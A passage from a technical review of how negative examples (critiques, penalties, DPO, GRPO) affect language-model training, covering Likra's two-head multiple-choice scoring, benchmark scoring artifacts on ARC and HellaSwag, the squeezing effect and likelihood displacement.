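where x is the question, y is somebody's answer to it, and c is a critique of that answer, made up of tokens cₜ. For the compound question, the prompt would include "salt water", and the target might be "This is wrong. Salt water is a mixture, and the only compound listed is table salt." Training makes the critique more likely. It applies no direct push, up or down, to "salt water" as an answer to the original question.

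The critique is a positive example in the sense that the loss only raises the likelihood of correct text. Yet it contains far more information about the error than a penalty does, because it gives the reason the answer is wrong. Training can therefore teach a model about wrong answers without penalising them. This distinction also matters for the results from learning theory, in which true sentences that rule out false ones can substitute for labelled errors.

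Wang and colleagues took 50,000 questions and answers from educational websites and had GPT-4o write critiques of the answers. GPT-4o marked about 56% of the answers correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 57.1% on six mathematics benchmarks after training on the critiques, compared with 50.4% after training on GPT-4o's own answers to questions from the same collection. Training on critiques beat the best supervised baseline by 3.5 points for DeepSeek-Math-7B and by 10.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

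Critiques are longer than answers, so they could have helped just by providing more text, but the score was still 55.2% when the critiques were about as long as ordinary answers. The method also worked despite mistakes in the critiques. Wang and colleagues read 50 of them and found inaccuracies in about 20%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from seeing errors, because more than half of the critiques concerned correct answers, and explaining why an answer is right could also be useful practice.

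Training on tens of thousands of critiques improved the models' answers but didn't make the models reliable critics of their own work. When Wang and colleagues had a model critique and revise its answers at test time, it did worse than when it answered directly. It missed real errors and flagged correct solutions as wrong.

Corrections work in much the same way. A stronger model rewrites a failed solution into a right one, and the student trains on the result. Tian and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that other researchers train on both right and wrong solutions, with a marker before each to show which kind it is. At test time, a user can include the marker for right solutions. Training then makes wrong solutions more likely only when the other marker is present, so one model does what Likra uses two heads to do.

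### Loss of diversity

The main objection to training models only on their own correct answers is that the models stop exploring. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 rounds, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attributed the slowdown to a much faster fall in entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. This left the RAFT++ model with fewer different solutions to learn from. Zhu, Xia and colleagues found a similar narrowing when they rewarded right solutions without penalising wrong ones.

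Xiong and colleagues also tried a looser limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability. This kept the Llama model's entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ late in training. If wrong solutions help mainly by preserving diversity, a change to the training settings can provide at least some of that benefit without them.

Positive-only training can fail more severely in small models. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 1,800 grade-school problems. They compared GRPO with RAFT and with a positive-only version of GRPO that ignores solutions scoring below the group average. The half-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 19.8% on five English mathematics tests before training, 25.6% after GRPO, 17.0% after positive-only GRPO and 8.7% after RAFT. Under both positive-only methods,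 its responses shrank to almost nothing within 20 steps. The 1- and 1.5-billion-parameter models kept producing longer responses, and their scores after positive-only training were at most 1.6 points below their GRPO scores.

Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is indispensable, which is too strong for the larger models. Even the collapse may have another cause. Their reward gave 1 point for a right answer and 0.1 for using the required format, and their version of RAFT trained on the highest-scoring response to each problem. When every response was wrong, it could therefore train on a wrong answer in the right format. Positive-only GRPO has the same weakness, so neither method trained purely on correct answers, and the smallest model would have had this problem most often.

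Another reply is that fine-tuning on correct answers alone can hurt a model that has already imitated many correct solutions. Yang and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on solutions from its stronger R1 model. Further fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 by 7.5 points. All the methods that also used wrong solutions, including DPO, did better. The researchers suspect that the model had already seen many of the questions and so had little left to learn from the correct solutions.

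### What a matched comparison would measure

None of these experiments settles whether correct answers alone can teach a model to reject plausible wrong ones. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same questions with the same amount of computation, penalise wrong answers in only one, and then measure the probability each copy assigns to plausible wrong answers on new questions.

It is hard to match computation across these methods. RAFT and GRPO use the same amount to generate solutions, but RAFT then trains on only some of them, so an equal number of rounds gives it less training. Critique fine-tuning needs fewer updates than reinforcement learning but depends on a stronger model to write the critiques. The comparison between DPO and supervised fine-tuning on identical chosen responses comes closest to a fair test, though its rejected responses were unchecked samples. Its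 results are also benchmark scores, which can rise while a plausible wrong answer remains just as likely.

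## Whether the jump comes from how multiple-choice answers are scored

Likra changed the scoring rule as well as the training data, so much of its gain could come from fixing a poor test, with little change in what the model knows or would write. On this reading, scoring each answer separately hides knowledge that the base model already has, and wrong options have features that a second head can learn to spot. The suddenness of the jump would then come from measuring accuracy after very few weight updates.

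The studies below provide good evidence about these tests and scoring rules, but none of them evaluates Likra, so applying their findings to Hamdan and Yuret's result is an inference.

### Showing the model all the options

A student reads every option before choosing one, but separate-answer scoring doesn't let the model do this. Joint-option scoring does, because the prompt lists the options with letters. The software then compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D.

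*In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) tested a dozen open models on ARC's Challenge Set with and without showing them the answer options, and all of them did better when they saw the options. Mistral-7B-v0.1, the base model in Hamdan and Yuret's main experiment, rose from 54.1% to 74.6%. One reason is that some questions require comparing the options. "Puppy" is the right answer to "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one is an elephant.

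GPT-4o classified 31% of the Challenge questions as hard to answer without seeing the other options. That seems too high. One of the examples in its instructions asks which tool is best for seeing the cells in an oak leaf, and "a microscope" is a good answer whatever the alternatives are. Also, a scorer that never compared options would get about 77% if it answered the other 69% correctly and guessed on the rest, and Likra got 81%.

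*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, provides a closer comparison because its separate-answer score for Mistral almost matches Hamdan and Yuret's. The table gives percentages for Mistral-7B-v0.1.

| Source | Training | Scoring | ARC Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | none | separate | 60.2 | 83.0 |
| Gu and colleagues | none | joint | 78.6 | 71.5 |
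| Hamdan and Yuret | none | separate | 60.0 | 83.2 |
| Hamdan and Yuret | positive-only | separate | 66.3 | 84.7 |
| Hamdan and Yuret | Likra | separate, two heads | 81.2 | 96.3 |

Listing the answer options raised the ARC score by 18 points without any training, compared with 21 points for Likra. The prompts differed, with Gu and colleagues putting five chosen examples before each question and Hamdan and Yuret putting 25 random ones. The remaining 2.6-point gap is less than twice its standard error.

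Scoring answers separately also lowers the scores of much larger models. Llama 3 70B, which has ten times as many parameters as Mistral, scored 69.0% when Gu and colleagues scored its answers separately and 93.7% when they listed the options. A seven-billion-parameter Likra does better than Llama 3 70B under separate scoring, so the test is measuring something besides knowledge of school science.

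These results support Hamdan and Yuret's view that the base model already had most of the knowledge it needed. They weaken the case that training on wrong answers is a special way to draw out that knowledge, because listing the options does nearly as well. They also suggest that part of the 15-point gap between Likra and positive-only fine-tuning arose because the scoring method put the positive-only model at a disadvantage.

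Joint-option scoring also has faults. It gives the model extra information by letting it compare options and eliminate some. Likra reached 81% without that information. Joint-option scoring also requires the model to use lettered options, a separate skill that weaker models lack. Falcon-7B scored 49.7% on ARC when the options were scored separately, but 27.2%, close to chance, when they were listed together.

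On HellaSwag, listing the options lowered Mistral's score by more than 11 points. Gu and colleagues link this drop to the task, because choosing the most likely ending to a passage is what a language model learns to do in pre-training. Scoring each option separately therefore doesn't seem to understate Mistral's ability on HellaSwag, so Likra's 13-point gain there needs another explanation.

### Competition between wordings

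*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) identified a more specific fault in ranking answers by likelihood. A language model spreads its probability over every possible wording, including many that aren't among the options. In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". The model may give nearly all its probability to some kind of bath, but most of that may go to "bathtub", which isn't an option. The rare phrase "whirlpool bath" can then score lower than a common word that makes less sense.

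Their correction compares how likely an answer is after the question with its prior likelihood, which is how likely the same answer is after a short neutral prompt u, such as "Answer:".

corrected score(a) = log p(a | q) − log p(a | u)

The score measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Option | Likelihood after the question | Prior likelihood | Ratio |
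|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.010 | 0.005 | 2 |
| puddle | 0.006 | 0.0006 | 10 |
| coffee cup | 0.002 | 0.001 | 2 |
| whirlpool bath | 0.0008 | 0.00001 | 80 |

"Whirlpool bath" ranks last by ordinary likelihood. But it is 80 times as likely with the question as without it, so it ranks first by the corrected score.

The correction helps much more on some tests than on others. With the largest GPT-3 model, Holtzman and colleagues used it to raise accuracy on OpenBookQA, another set of school science questions, from 43.8% with length-adjusted likelihood to 58.0%. On ARC's Challenge Set, accuracy rose only from 43.2% to 45.5%. Researchers still use the correction on the Challenge Set, as in *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025).

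For Mistral on ARC, though, the correction doesn't help. Gu and colleagues measured 59.6% with it and 60.2% with ordinary per-character scoring. On HellaSwag, it lowered Mistral's score from 83.0% to 70.3%. Holtzman and colleagues saw a similar drop with GPT-3 and suggest that many of HellaSwag's wrong endings are strange even without the context. Ordinary likelihood scoring gives such endings lower scores, but the correction largely removes that penalty.

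A fixed prior therefore can't explain Likra's gains on either benchmark. If the negative head works as this kind of correction, it must correct better than a fixed prior does.

### The negative head as a learned correction

Likra's score has the same form as the corrected score, with the negative head's likelihood p⁻(a | q) in place of the prior p(a | u). The resemblance is closest when the wrong answers have nothing to do with their questions. Suppose that Hamdan and Yuret draw them at random from a pool in which answer a has frequency r(a). The average training loss for any question is then

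−Σₐ r(a) log p⁻(a | q)

This is lowest when p⁻(a | q) equals r(a). A perfectly trained head would estimate only how common each answer is in the pool, regardless of the question, so subtracting its log-likelihood would be a prior correction. Real heads are trained on only some of the possible answers and start as copies of the base model, so they would learn this imperfectly.

That would explain why even HellaSwag phrases paired with science questions helped on ARC, and why wrong answers to other ARC questions worked better. Those answers come from science tests, so they give a more suitable prior for ARC than HellaSwag phrases do. Hamdan and Yuret don't test this explanation. They could have checked whether the head's likelihoods stop depending on the question.

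The explanation fails for wrong answers to the *same* question, which worked best. The question helps a head trained on these answers predict them. For example, "hardness" is a likely wrong answer to a question about minerals but not to one about flowers. Subtracting the head's likelihood removes the advantage that "hardness" gets from its association with minerals, which a prior that ignores the question can't do.

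Most of Likra's advantage over positive-only fine-tuning depends on the negative examples coming from ARC, and some of it depends on matching each wrong answer to its question. This is the best reply to the view that the ARC result is only a scoring effect. The negative examples still correct a score, but removing the advantage a wrong answer gets from being on topic is also a way of recognising near misses, so the two descriptions don't really conflict here.

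### Recognising wrong options by their style

A negative head could also learn what wrong options tend to look like. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the answer options from ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model did significantly better than a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. Llama 2 70B answered 58.5% of HellaSwag correctly this way.

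Balepur and colleagues then trained a smaller model, T5-Large, on the options alone. It reached 72.1% on HellaSwag but stayed close to the baseline on ARC. So ARC's right and wrong options don't seem to differ in any simple stylistic way that a model can learn from the training set.

The larger models' success on ARC without the questions seems to come from knowledge acquired in pre-training, and sometimes from inferring the question. One ARC question asks why electricians wear rubber boots and gloves. Given only its options, all about properties of rubber, Falcon 40B produced a question about why people who work with electrical equipment wear rubber-soled shoes. It then correctly chose the option that rubber is a nonconductor. Models did worse on ARC when they judged each option by itself without the question than when they saw all the options. Likra scores options one at a time, so it can't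 use comparisons between them.

HellaSwag is much more vulnerable. The original GPT, from 2018, generated its wrong endings, one of which recommends improving a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" seats. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set, the same number that Hamdan and Yuret used for testing. Gemini flagged at least one wrong ending as completely implausible in 85.1% of questions, but flagged the right ending as illogical in only 3.2%.

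The study's figures on grammar are less striking than they look, because they count errors differently for right and wrong endings. Gemini found errors or typos in 24.1% of right endings, and in at least one of the three wrong endings for 68.6% of questions. If errors occurred independently, a rate of about 32% per wrong ending would produce the 68.6%.

Chizhov and colleagues also removed the description that the ending is supposed to complete. On average, the models kept 68% of their choices. Many of these were wrong, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. OLMo 2 32B, an open model, still got about 65% right without the description, compared with 87% with it.

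Likra's 96.3% on HellaSwag may be too high for a scorer that judges endings only by their meaning. Gemini labelled 8.0% of the questions as having more than one correct ending and 1.1% as having the wrong ending marked correct. A perfect judge of meaning would have to guess on the first group and would get the second wrong, for a score of about 95%. Gemini's labels contain errors, so the gap is only a hint that the negative head also learned to recognise GPT's style.

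Hamdan and Yuret present the second benchmark as evidence that the effect is general. It does rule out a flaw in one test as the cause. Listing the options helps Mistral on ARC but not on HellaSwag, and style reveals many answers on HellaSwag but apparently not on ARC. If the jump is an artifact of the tests, it therefore needs a different explanation for each benchmark. That makes the artifact account more complicated but not implausible, because a negative head can learn whatever separates right from wrong options on a given test.

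### How accuracy can leap while likelihoods change smoothly

Accuracy depends only on whether the right option ranks first, so a small change in likelihoods can turn many wrong answers into right ones at once. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo similarly argued in 2023 that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models grow because all-or-nothing measures can make smooth improvement look like a jump.

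Suppose the right option's lead over the highest-scoring wrong option varies between questions along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy is the share of the curve above zero. If the mean lead doubles from 0.45 to 0.90, accuracy rises from 67% to 82%. A mean lead that grows gradually, in proportion to the number of negative examples, could therefore produce a jump in accuracy about as large as the one between 64 and 128 examples.

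But one common version of this argument doesn't fit Likra. In a single model, training might slowly wear down the head start that plausible wrong answers have, and accuracy would leap when many of them lost it at about the same time. In Likra that head start cancels from the beginning, because both heads start as the same model. With w at 1, the score is

score(a) = Δ⁺(a) − Δ⁻(a)

where Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the changes in the answer's log-likelihood during the training of the positive and negative heads. If all these changes grew in proportion to one another, the order of the options would never change. Accuracy would reach its final level at the first update and stay there. A later jump means either that the pattern of changes shifts during training or that noise hides the earliest changes.

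Rounding errors could be one source of such noise. Gu and colleagues point out that small differences in computer arithmetic can change which option scores highest when two scores are very close. After only a few updates, all of Likra's scores are close to zero.

The training settings limit how quickly the scores can grow. Hamdan and Yuret used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001, which typically moves each trainable number by no more than about 0.0001 per update. At 64 examples, after 8 updates, no number has moved much more than 0.0008, and at 128 examples the limit is about 0.0016. How far a head can move from the base model therefore depends heavily on the number of updates, whatever the examples contain.

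The "few hundred" examples needed for the jump may thus depend as much on the batch size and learning rate as on the value of wrong answers. With one example per update, 8 and 16 updates would take only 8 and 16 examples, so the jump might come much earlier, although updates based on single examples are noisier. The whole critical phase already falls within the first 4% of the training set, but the logarithmic axis makes it look longer.

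None of this explains how high accuracy goes. The number of updates can determine when the two heads differ enough to compare, but it can't make the negative head raise the likelihood of wrong answers and lower the likelihood of right ones on questions it has never seen. It also can't explain why wrong answers to the same question work better than unrelated text, since those runs used the same method and differed in their examples.

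### Errors that disappear in multiple choice

Evidence from outside these benchmarks also suggests that a question's format affects how much a model seems to know. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four models 2,256 factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of, first as open questions and then with four options. Rana counted an error on an open question as recovered if the model picked the right option in at least three of four orderings of the options.

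By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B recovered 60% of its errors, Qwen2.5-7B 54%, Gemma-2-9B 52% and Llama-3.2-1B only 6%. A model that guessed at random each time would pass this test about 5% of the time, so Llama-3.2-1B's result is close to chance. A model with an arbitrary but stable preference among the options would pass 25% of the time, so luck could also explain part of each higher figure, but not most of it.

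The three larger models are about the size of Mistral-7B, and their results support the idea that a model often has usable knowledge even when it answers wrongly. In those cases, the right answer was usually a close second. Its rank among the candidate answers in the model's output predicted fairly well which errors the model would recover from. The model's confidence in its own reply was a poor predictor, and for Gemma-2-9B it was no better than chance. Comparing candidates, which Likra also relies on, can reveal information that the likelihood of a single reply doesn't contain.

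Rana's result also limits what Likra's accuracy can establish. More than half of these three models' wrong replies were to questions they would have got right on a multiple-choice test. A model can therefore choose well among options and still give the wrong answer when asked the question without them.

### Experiments that would decide the matter

Most of the experiments needed are cheap, because they reuse Hamdan and Yuret's models and data:

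- Score the base and positive-only models with the options listed, using the same 25 examples as in the Likra runs, and compare the results question by question. If Likra gains mostly on questions that the base model gets right when it sees the options, both methods are probably bringing out the same knowledge.
- Replace the negative head with a fixed prior while keeping the fine-tuned positive head. The published results for this correction on Mistral cover only the untrained model.
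- Train a negative head on *correct* answers to other ARC questions. These have the style of right answers but don't answer the question they accompany. If they work as well as wrong answers to other questions, the style of wrong options contributes nothing.
- Remove the questions at test time and score the options with both heads. High accuracy on HellaSwag would mean that Likra is mainly detecting machine-written text.
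- Vary the number of updates and the number of examples independently. Plotting the average gap between right and wrong scores next to accuracy would show whether the underlying change is sudden.
- Test Likra on WinoGrande, where a model must decide which of two words fills a blank in a sentence. The software inserts each word and compares the likelihood of the text that follows, which is identical in both cases, so different wordings don't compete. Style doesn't help much either. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the question text, Gemma 3 12B got 49.8% right, which is no better than a coin toss. A large gain from negative examples on this benchmark would be hard to explain by surface-form competition or by the style of the wrong options.

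## Where the probability goes when a wrong answer is penalised

Unlikelihood training, DPO and reinforcement learning lower the probability of wrong answers inside the model that writes the replies, which Likra does not do. The probability they remove has to go to other answers, which may be better or worse than the penalised ones.

### Wrong answers during positive-only training

Positive-only fine-tuning often makes plausible wrong answers more likely, at least at first. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned the small open model OPT-350M on only the preferred responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired dialogue replies. The log-likelihood of the rejected responses rose alongside that of the preferred ones, and some rejected responses became more likely than their preferred counterparts.

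Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, found the same effect in Llama-2-70B-Chat, a model 200 times as large. They had the model write 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem, then trained it on correct ones. Its wrong solutions also became more likely, and their log-likelihood stayed close to that of the correct ones. Training on the dataset's human-written solutions instead left a slightly wider gap between the model's correct and wrong solutions, but hardly raised the likelihood of the correct ones.

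Training on "table salt" makes an answer less likely to begin with "salt", so Hong and colleagues aren't quite right to blame the supervised loss for not directly penalising wrong tokens. But this training has no direct effect on the probability of "water" after "salt", and the same is true of most tokens in a long rejected response. Their probabilities change mainly through the weights that all contexts share, and a model that gets better at writing one reply usually gets better at writing similar ones, including bad ones.

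Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe these influences with a formula for how one training step changes the log-likelihood of some other response:

Δ log p ≈ −η × A × K × G

G is the difference between the model's current probabilities and the training target, and it determines the direction and strength of the update. K measures how much a weight change that helps the training answer also affects the other response. A accounts for the softmax, and η is the learning rate. K is large when the other response resembles the training answer, so training raises that response's probability too. This effect weakens as the model learns the answer and G shrinks. The other response's probability then starts to fall, because the training answer is still taking up more of the total probability.

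They tested this on six models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 training examples and measuring likelihoods on 500 of them every 25 updates. In one run, the log-likelihood of the preferred response rose from about −130 to −90 within eight epochs. The log-likelihoods of rejected responses and of rephrasings of the preferred response rose slightly and then fell. The words of the preferred response in random order became less likely from the start, as the formula predicts for text with a small K.

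This pattern may explain why Hamdan and Yuret found a slight fall in the probability of the leading wrong options, while Hong and colleagues found a rise. Hamdan and Yuret's answers were also only a few words long, so a larger share of the tokens competed directly with the correct ones.

### An account of hallucination after fine-tuning

Throughout Ren and Sutherland's supervised runs, the likelihood of answering a question with the preferred answer to a *different* training question kept rising. Training raises an answer's likelihood after its own question, and some of that increase carries over to other questions. They suggest that fine-tuning could strengthen hallucination by leading a model to answer question A with phrases or facts it learned for question B.

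*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives an example from other researchers in which a model is asked for Python code that computes an F1 score with the scikit-learn library and imports a function called "fscore". The library has no such function, but people use the word in forum posts about F1 scores, which the model may have seen in training. Ren expects the effect to be stronger when the two questions are similar.

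Ren calls this explanation hypothetical, and the evidence for it is indirect. A log-likelihood of −130 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶, so even after a large rise, the model has almost no chance of producing that exact response. The experiment measured the likelihood of complete responses and didn't count false statements in generated text. The experiment does identify a weakness of positive-only training, since the loss on correct answers never directly discourages a model from answering one question with the correct answer to another.

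### How a penalty changes the other probabilities

Suppose that an answer is a single token, and that training penalises option k by taking a step that reduces log pₖ. From the softmax,

log pₖ = aₖ − log Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

The derivative of this with respect to the option's own score aₖ is 1 − pₖ, and its derivative with respect to any other score aⱼ is −pⱼ. A step of size η against the gradient therefore changes the scores as follows:

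- The penalised option's score falls by η × (1 − pₖ).
- Every other option's score rises by η × pⱼ, in proportion to its own probability.

The more likely an alternative already is, the more its score rises. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1 on invented probabilities for the question about which substance is a compound.

| Option | Before | After penalising "salt water" | After penalising "chlorine" |
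|---|---|---|---|
| salt water | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| table salt (correct) | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| sodium | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| chlorine | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Penalising "salt water", the most probable wrong answer, raises the probability of every other answer, and "table salt" becomes the most probable. When "chlorine" is penalised instead, only "salt water" becomes more probable. The correct answer loses probability even though its score rises by 0.30, because the score of "salt water" rises by 0.50. More than half of the probability "salt water" gains comes from "table salt" and "sodium", which training didn't penalise.

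A simple rule separates the two cases. The change in an option's log-probability is the change in its own score minus the average change in all the scores, weighted by probability. For a small step, this works out as

Δ log pⱼ ≈ η × (pⱼ + pₖ − Σᵢ pᵢ²)

An alternative gains probability only if its probability plus that of the penalised option exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is 0.365 here. "Salt water" has a probability of 0.50, which is already above 0.365, so penalising it raises the probability of every other option. "Chlorine" has a probability of only 0.05, so penalising it raises only options above 0.315, and "table salt", at 0.30, is slightly too low.

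The sum of the squared probabilities approaches one when a model is confident. If the leading token has a probability of 0.95, the sum is at least 0.90, and penalising a token with a probability of 0.001 lowers the probability of every token except the leading one.

If training acted only on the scores, penalising a leading wrong answer would therefore raise the probability of the next most likely answer the most. This would help when the correct answer is a close second, which Rana found was often the case when models answered wrongly. If the wrong answer "sodium" were second instead, it would gain most of the probability that the leading answer lost.

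### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland call this shift towards the most likely output the squeezing effect. They proved that, in a softmax classifier where training changes only the last layer, penalising an option always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely other option. They also say that likely options tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, and that the effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is more concentrated or the penalised option is less likely.

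The researchers looked for the effect in off-policy DPO, where the model may be very unlikely to write the rejected response itself. The preferred response's lead over the rejected one kept growing, but both eventually became less likely, as did their rephrasings and every other response they tracked.

To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely next token at every position in the preferred response. The total log-likelihood of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, a larger gain than the preferred response made in supervised fine-tuning. Together, the tokens don't form text the model would write, because each was predicted from the preferred response up to that point, not from the most likely tokens before it. But the rise means the model's predictions became much more concentrated, which Ren and Sutherland suggest could be why some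 models repeat phrases after preference training.

The effect was stronger when the model had more supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which fits the tendency of concentrated distributions to squeeze more. The effect is also a reason to penalise a model's own mistakes. The model finds these responses fairly likely, so penalising them is more like the "salt water" case than the "chlorine" case.

DPO also raises the preferred response, which the single-penalty example leaves out. When both responses are single tokens that follow the same prompt, the preferred token's score rises and the rejected token's score falls by the same amount. The two gradients cancel for every other token, so no other score changes. If the two scores each change by 1, preferring "table salt" to "chlorine" raises the probability of "table salt" from 0.30 to 0.55 and lowers that of "salt water" from 0.50 to 0.34.

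Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation but argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts differ. In long responses, the contexts differ as soon as the two texts diverge, and the penalty then acts on tokens in contexts where no preferred token balances it.

### When the preferred response also becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that a preferred response one token long often loses probability under DPO, which could not happen if training changed only the scores. They call this likelihood displacement, and describe it as benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

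Their simplest experiment used prompts that contain a statement and ask the model to answer in a single token whether it agrees. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability at the start and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Opposed or less agreeable tokens that gained |
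|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |

Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made it say "Yes". In the last row, the probability of the preferred answer fell even more, but this did no harm because the probability moved to other ways of writing "yes", such as in lowercase or with a leading space.

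This happens because training changes weights, which affect many scores at once. A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden vector. It also stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and a token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden vector. To raise the score of "No" relative to "Never", training moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector.

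Suppose each vector has only one coordinate, which measures agreement, with invented values of −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". Subtracting the value for "Never" from the value for "No" gives +1, so training moves the hidden vector towards agreement. A move of one unit lowers the score of "Never" by 3 and that of "No" by 2, and raises that of "Yes" by 2. "No" therefore rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" rises relative to both. Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, and training also changes the token vectors, but Razin and colleagues derive the same kind of dependence on the difference between the two answers' token vectors.

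Displacement doesn't always make a model worse. *AIPO* (2024) reports that one variant of DPO improved performance even though both preferred and rejected responses became less likely. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has improved general instruction following in many studies, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

It was harmful in their experiment on refusals. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, had each model write two responses to every prompt, and trained it by DPO to prefer refusals. When both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts.

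For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training therefore penalised one refusal in favour of another, much as it had penalised "Never" in favour of "No", and probability moved to answers that complied with the request.

### Measuring the similarity of a pair

Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. They call it the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. To calculate it, they run the model on each response and add up the hidden vectors from all its positions. Writing H⁺ and H⁻ for the sums for the preferred and rejected responses,

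CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

The first term estimates how much penalising the rejected response also lowers the likelihood of the preferred one. The second estimates how much training on the preferred response raises its likelihood. When the model represents the two responses similarly, the first term is large, and the penalty can outweigh the direct effect and make the preferred response less likely.

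The CHES score also depends on response length. If every hidden vector were the same and had length 1, a preferred response of 10 tokens and a rejected one of 15 would score 150 − 100 = 50. With the lengths swapped, the score would be 150 − 225 = −75. In real data, too, pairs with high scores often had longer rejected responses, so Razin and colleagues adjusted the score for length when they used it to select data.

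The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden vector freely, and it sets some varying coefficients to one, so the score needed testing. Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group. The likelihood of preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement, so two answers with similar wording aren't necessarily a risky pair.

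Many public preference pairs seem to contain very similar responses. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found one UltraFeedback pair in which both responses were "Female." and another in which the responses differed in little more than the phrase "the protagonist". In a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, the gradients of the two responses' log-likelihoods pointed in broadly the same direction for 71.4% of their test pairs. For such pairs, a small gradient step that makes the rejected response less likely also makes the preferred one less likely.

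### Penalties over a whole training run

The squeezing effect describes a single training step. Wang and colleagues argue that the effect can be a poor guide to a long training run in which penalties and rewards interact. They developed a method called endpoint probing to measure how much each contributes.

After training, they take the finished model's most likely responses to a set of held-out prompts and call these the endpoints. They then go back to models saved during training and calculate

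δ = ∇L(end) · ∇L(part)

L(end) is the negative log-likelihood of the endpoints, and L(part) is either the reward or the penalty part of the training loss. A step on that part moves the model towards its eventual responses if δ is positive and away from them if δ is negative. The δ score closely matched the actual effect of single steps.

When a model was trained only on penalties, the training steps consistently moved it towards the endpoints. In that case, penalties determine what the model eventually writes, as Ren and Sutherland's analysis suggests.

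DPO gave a different result. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback and probed it with held-out prompts from the same dataset. The reward on preferred responses moved the model towards the endpoints, while the penalty had no clear effect in that direction. On prompts from a different dataset of helpful dialogues, the reward moved the model towards the endpoints early in training and the penalty opposed this movement. Later the two effects reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar reversal.

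A penalty or reward that opposes the endpoints isn't necessarily harmful. Wang and colleagues removed the penalty early in training, when it opposed the endpoints, and in a separate run removed the reward late in training, when it opposed them. Both changes lowered the model's win rate. They conclude that the penalty acts as a regulariser early in training, keeping the model from following its training signal too closely, and shapes behaviour on new kinds of prompts only later. A version of DPO that gradually shifted weight from the reward to the penalty won more comparisons than the standard version.

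Squeezing could produce part of the late effect. A penalty tends to raise the probability of whichever response is already most likely. An endpoint is the final model's most likely response, so as training nears its end, the response that the penalty favours should increasingly match the endpoint. But the same should then happen on prompts from the training dataset, where Wang and colleagues found no clear effect.

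They found another pattern in two on-policy methods, GRPO and the older PPO (proximal policy optimization). Rewards consistently moved the model towards the endpoints and penalties pushed the other way, which fits the earlier finding that penalties preserve diversity. The endpoints are only what the model ended up writing, so these scores don't measure whether penalties made its answers more accurate.

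### Adding a supervised term

The most direct remedy for displacement is to add the supervised loss on the preferred response to the DPO loss. Pang and colleagues used

L = L(DPO) − α × log p(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺|

where |y⁺| is the length of the preferred response and α was 1. The extra term directly opposes any fall in the preferred response's likelihood. On GSM8K, the log-likelihood of right solutions fell under ordinary DPO and rose with the extra term, while wrong solutions became less likely.

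| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Supervised, on right solutions only | 65.2 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
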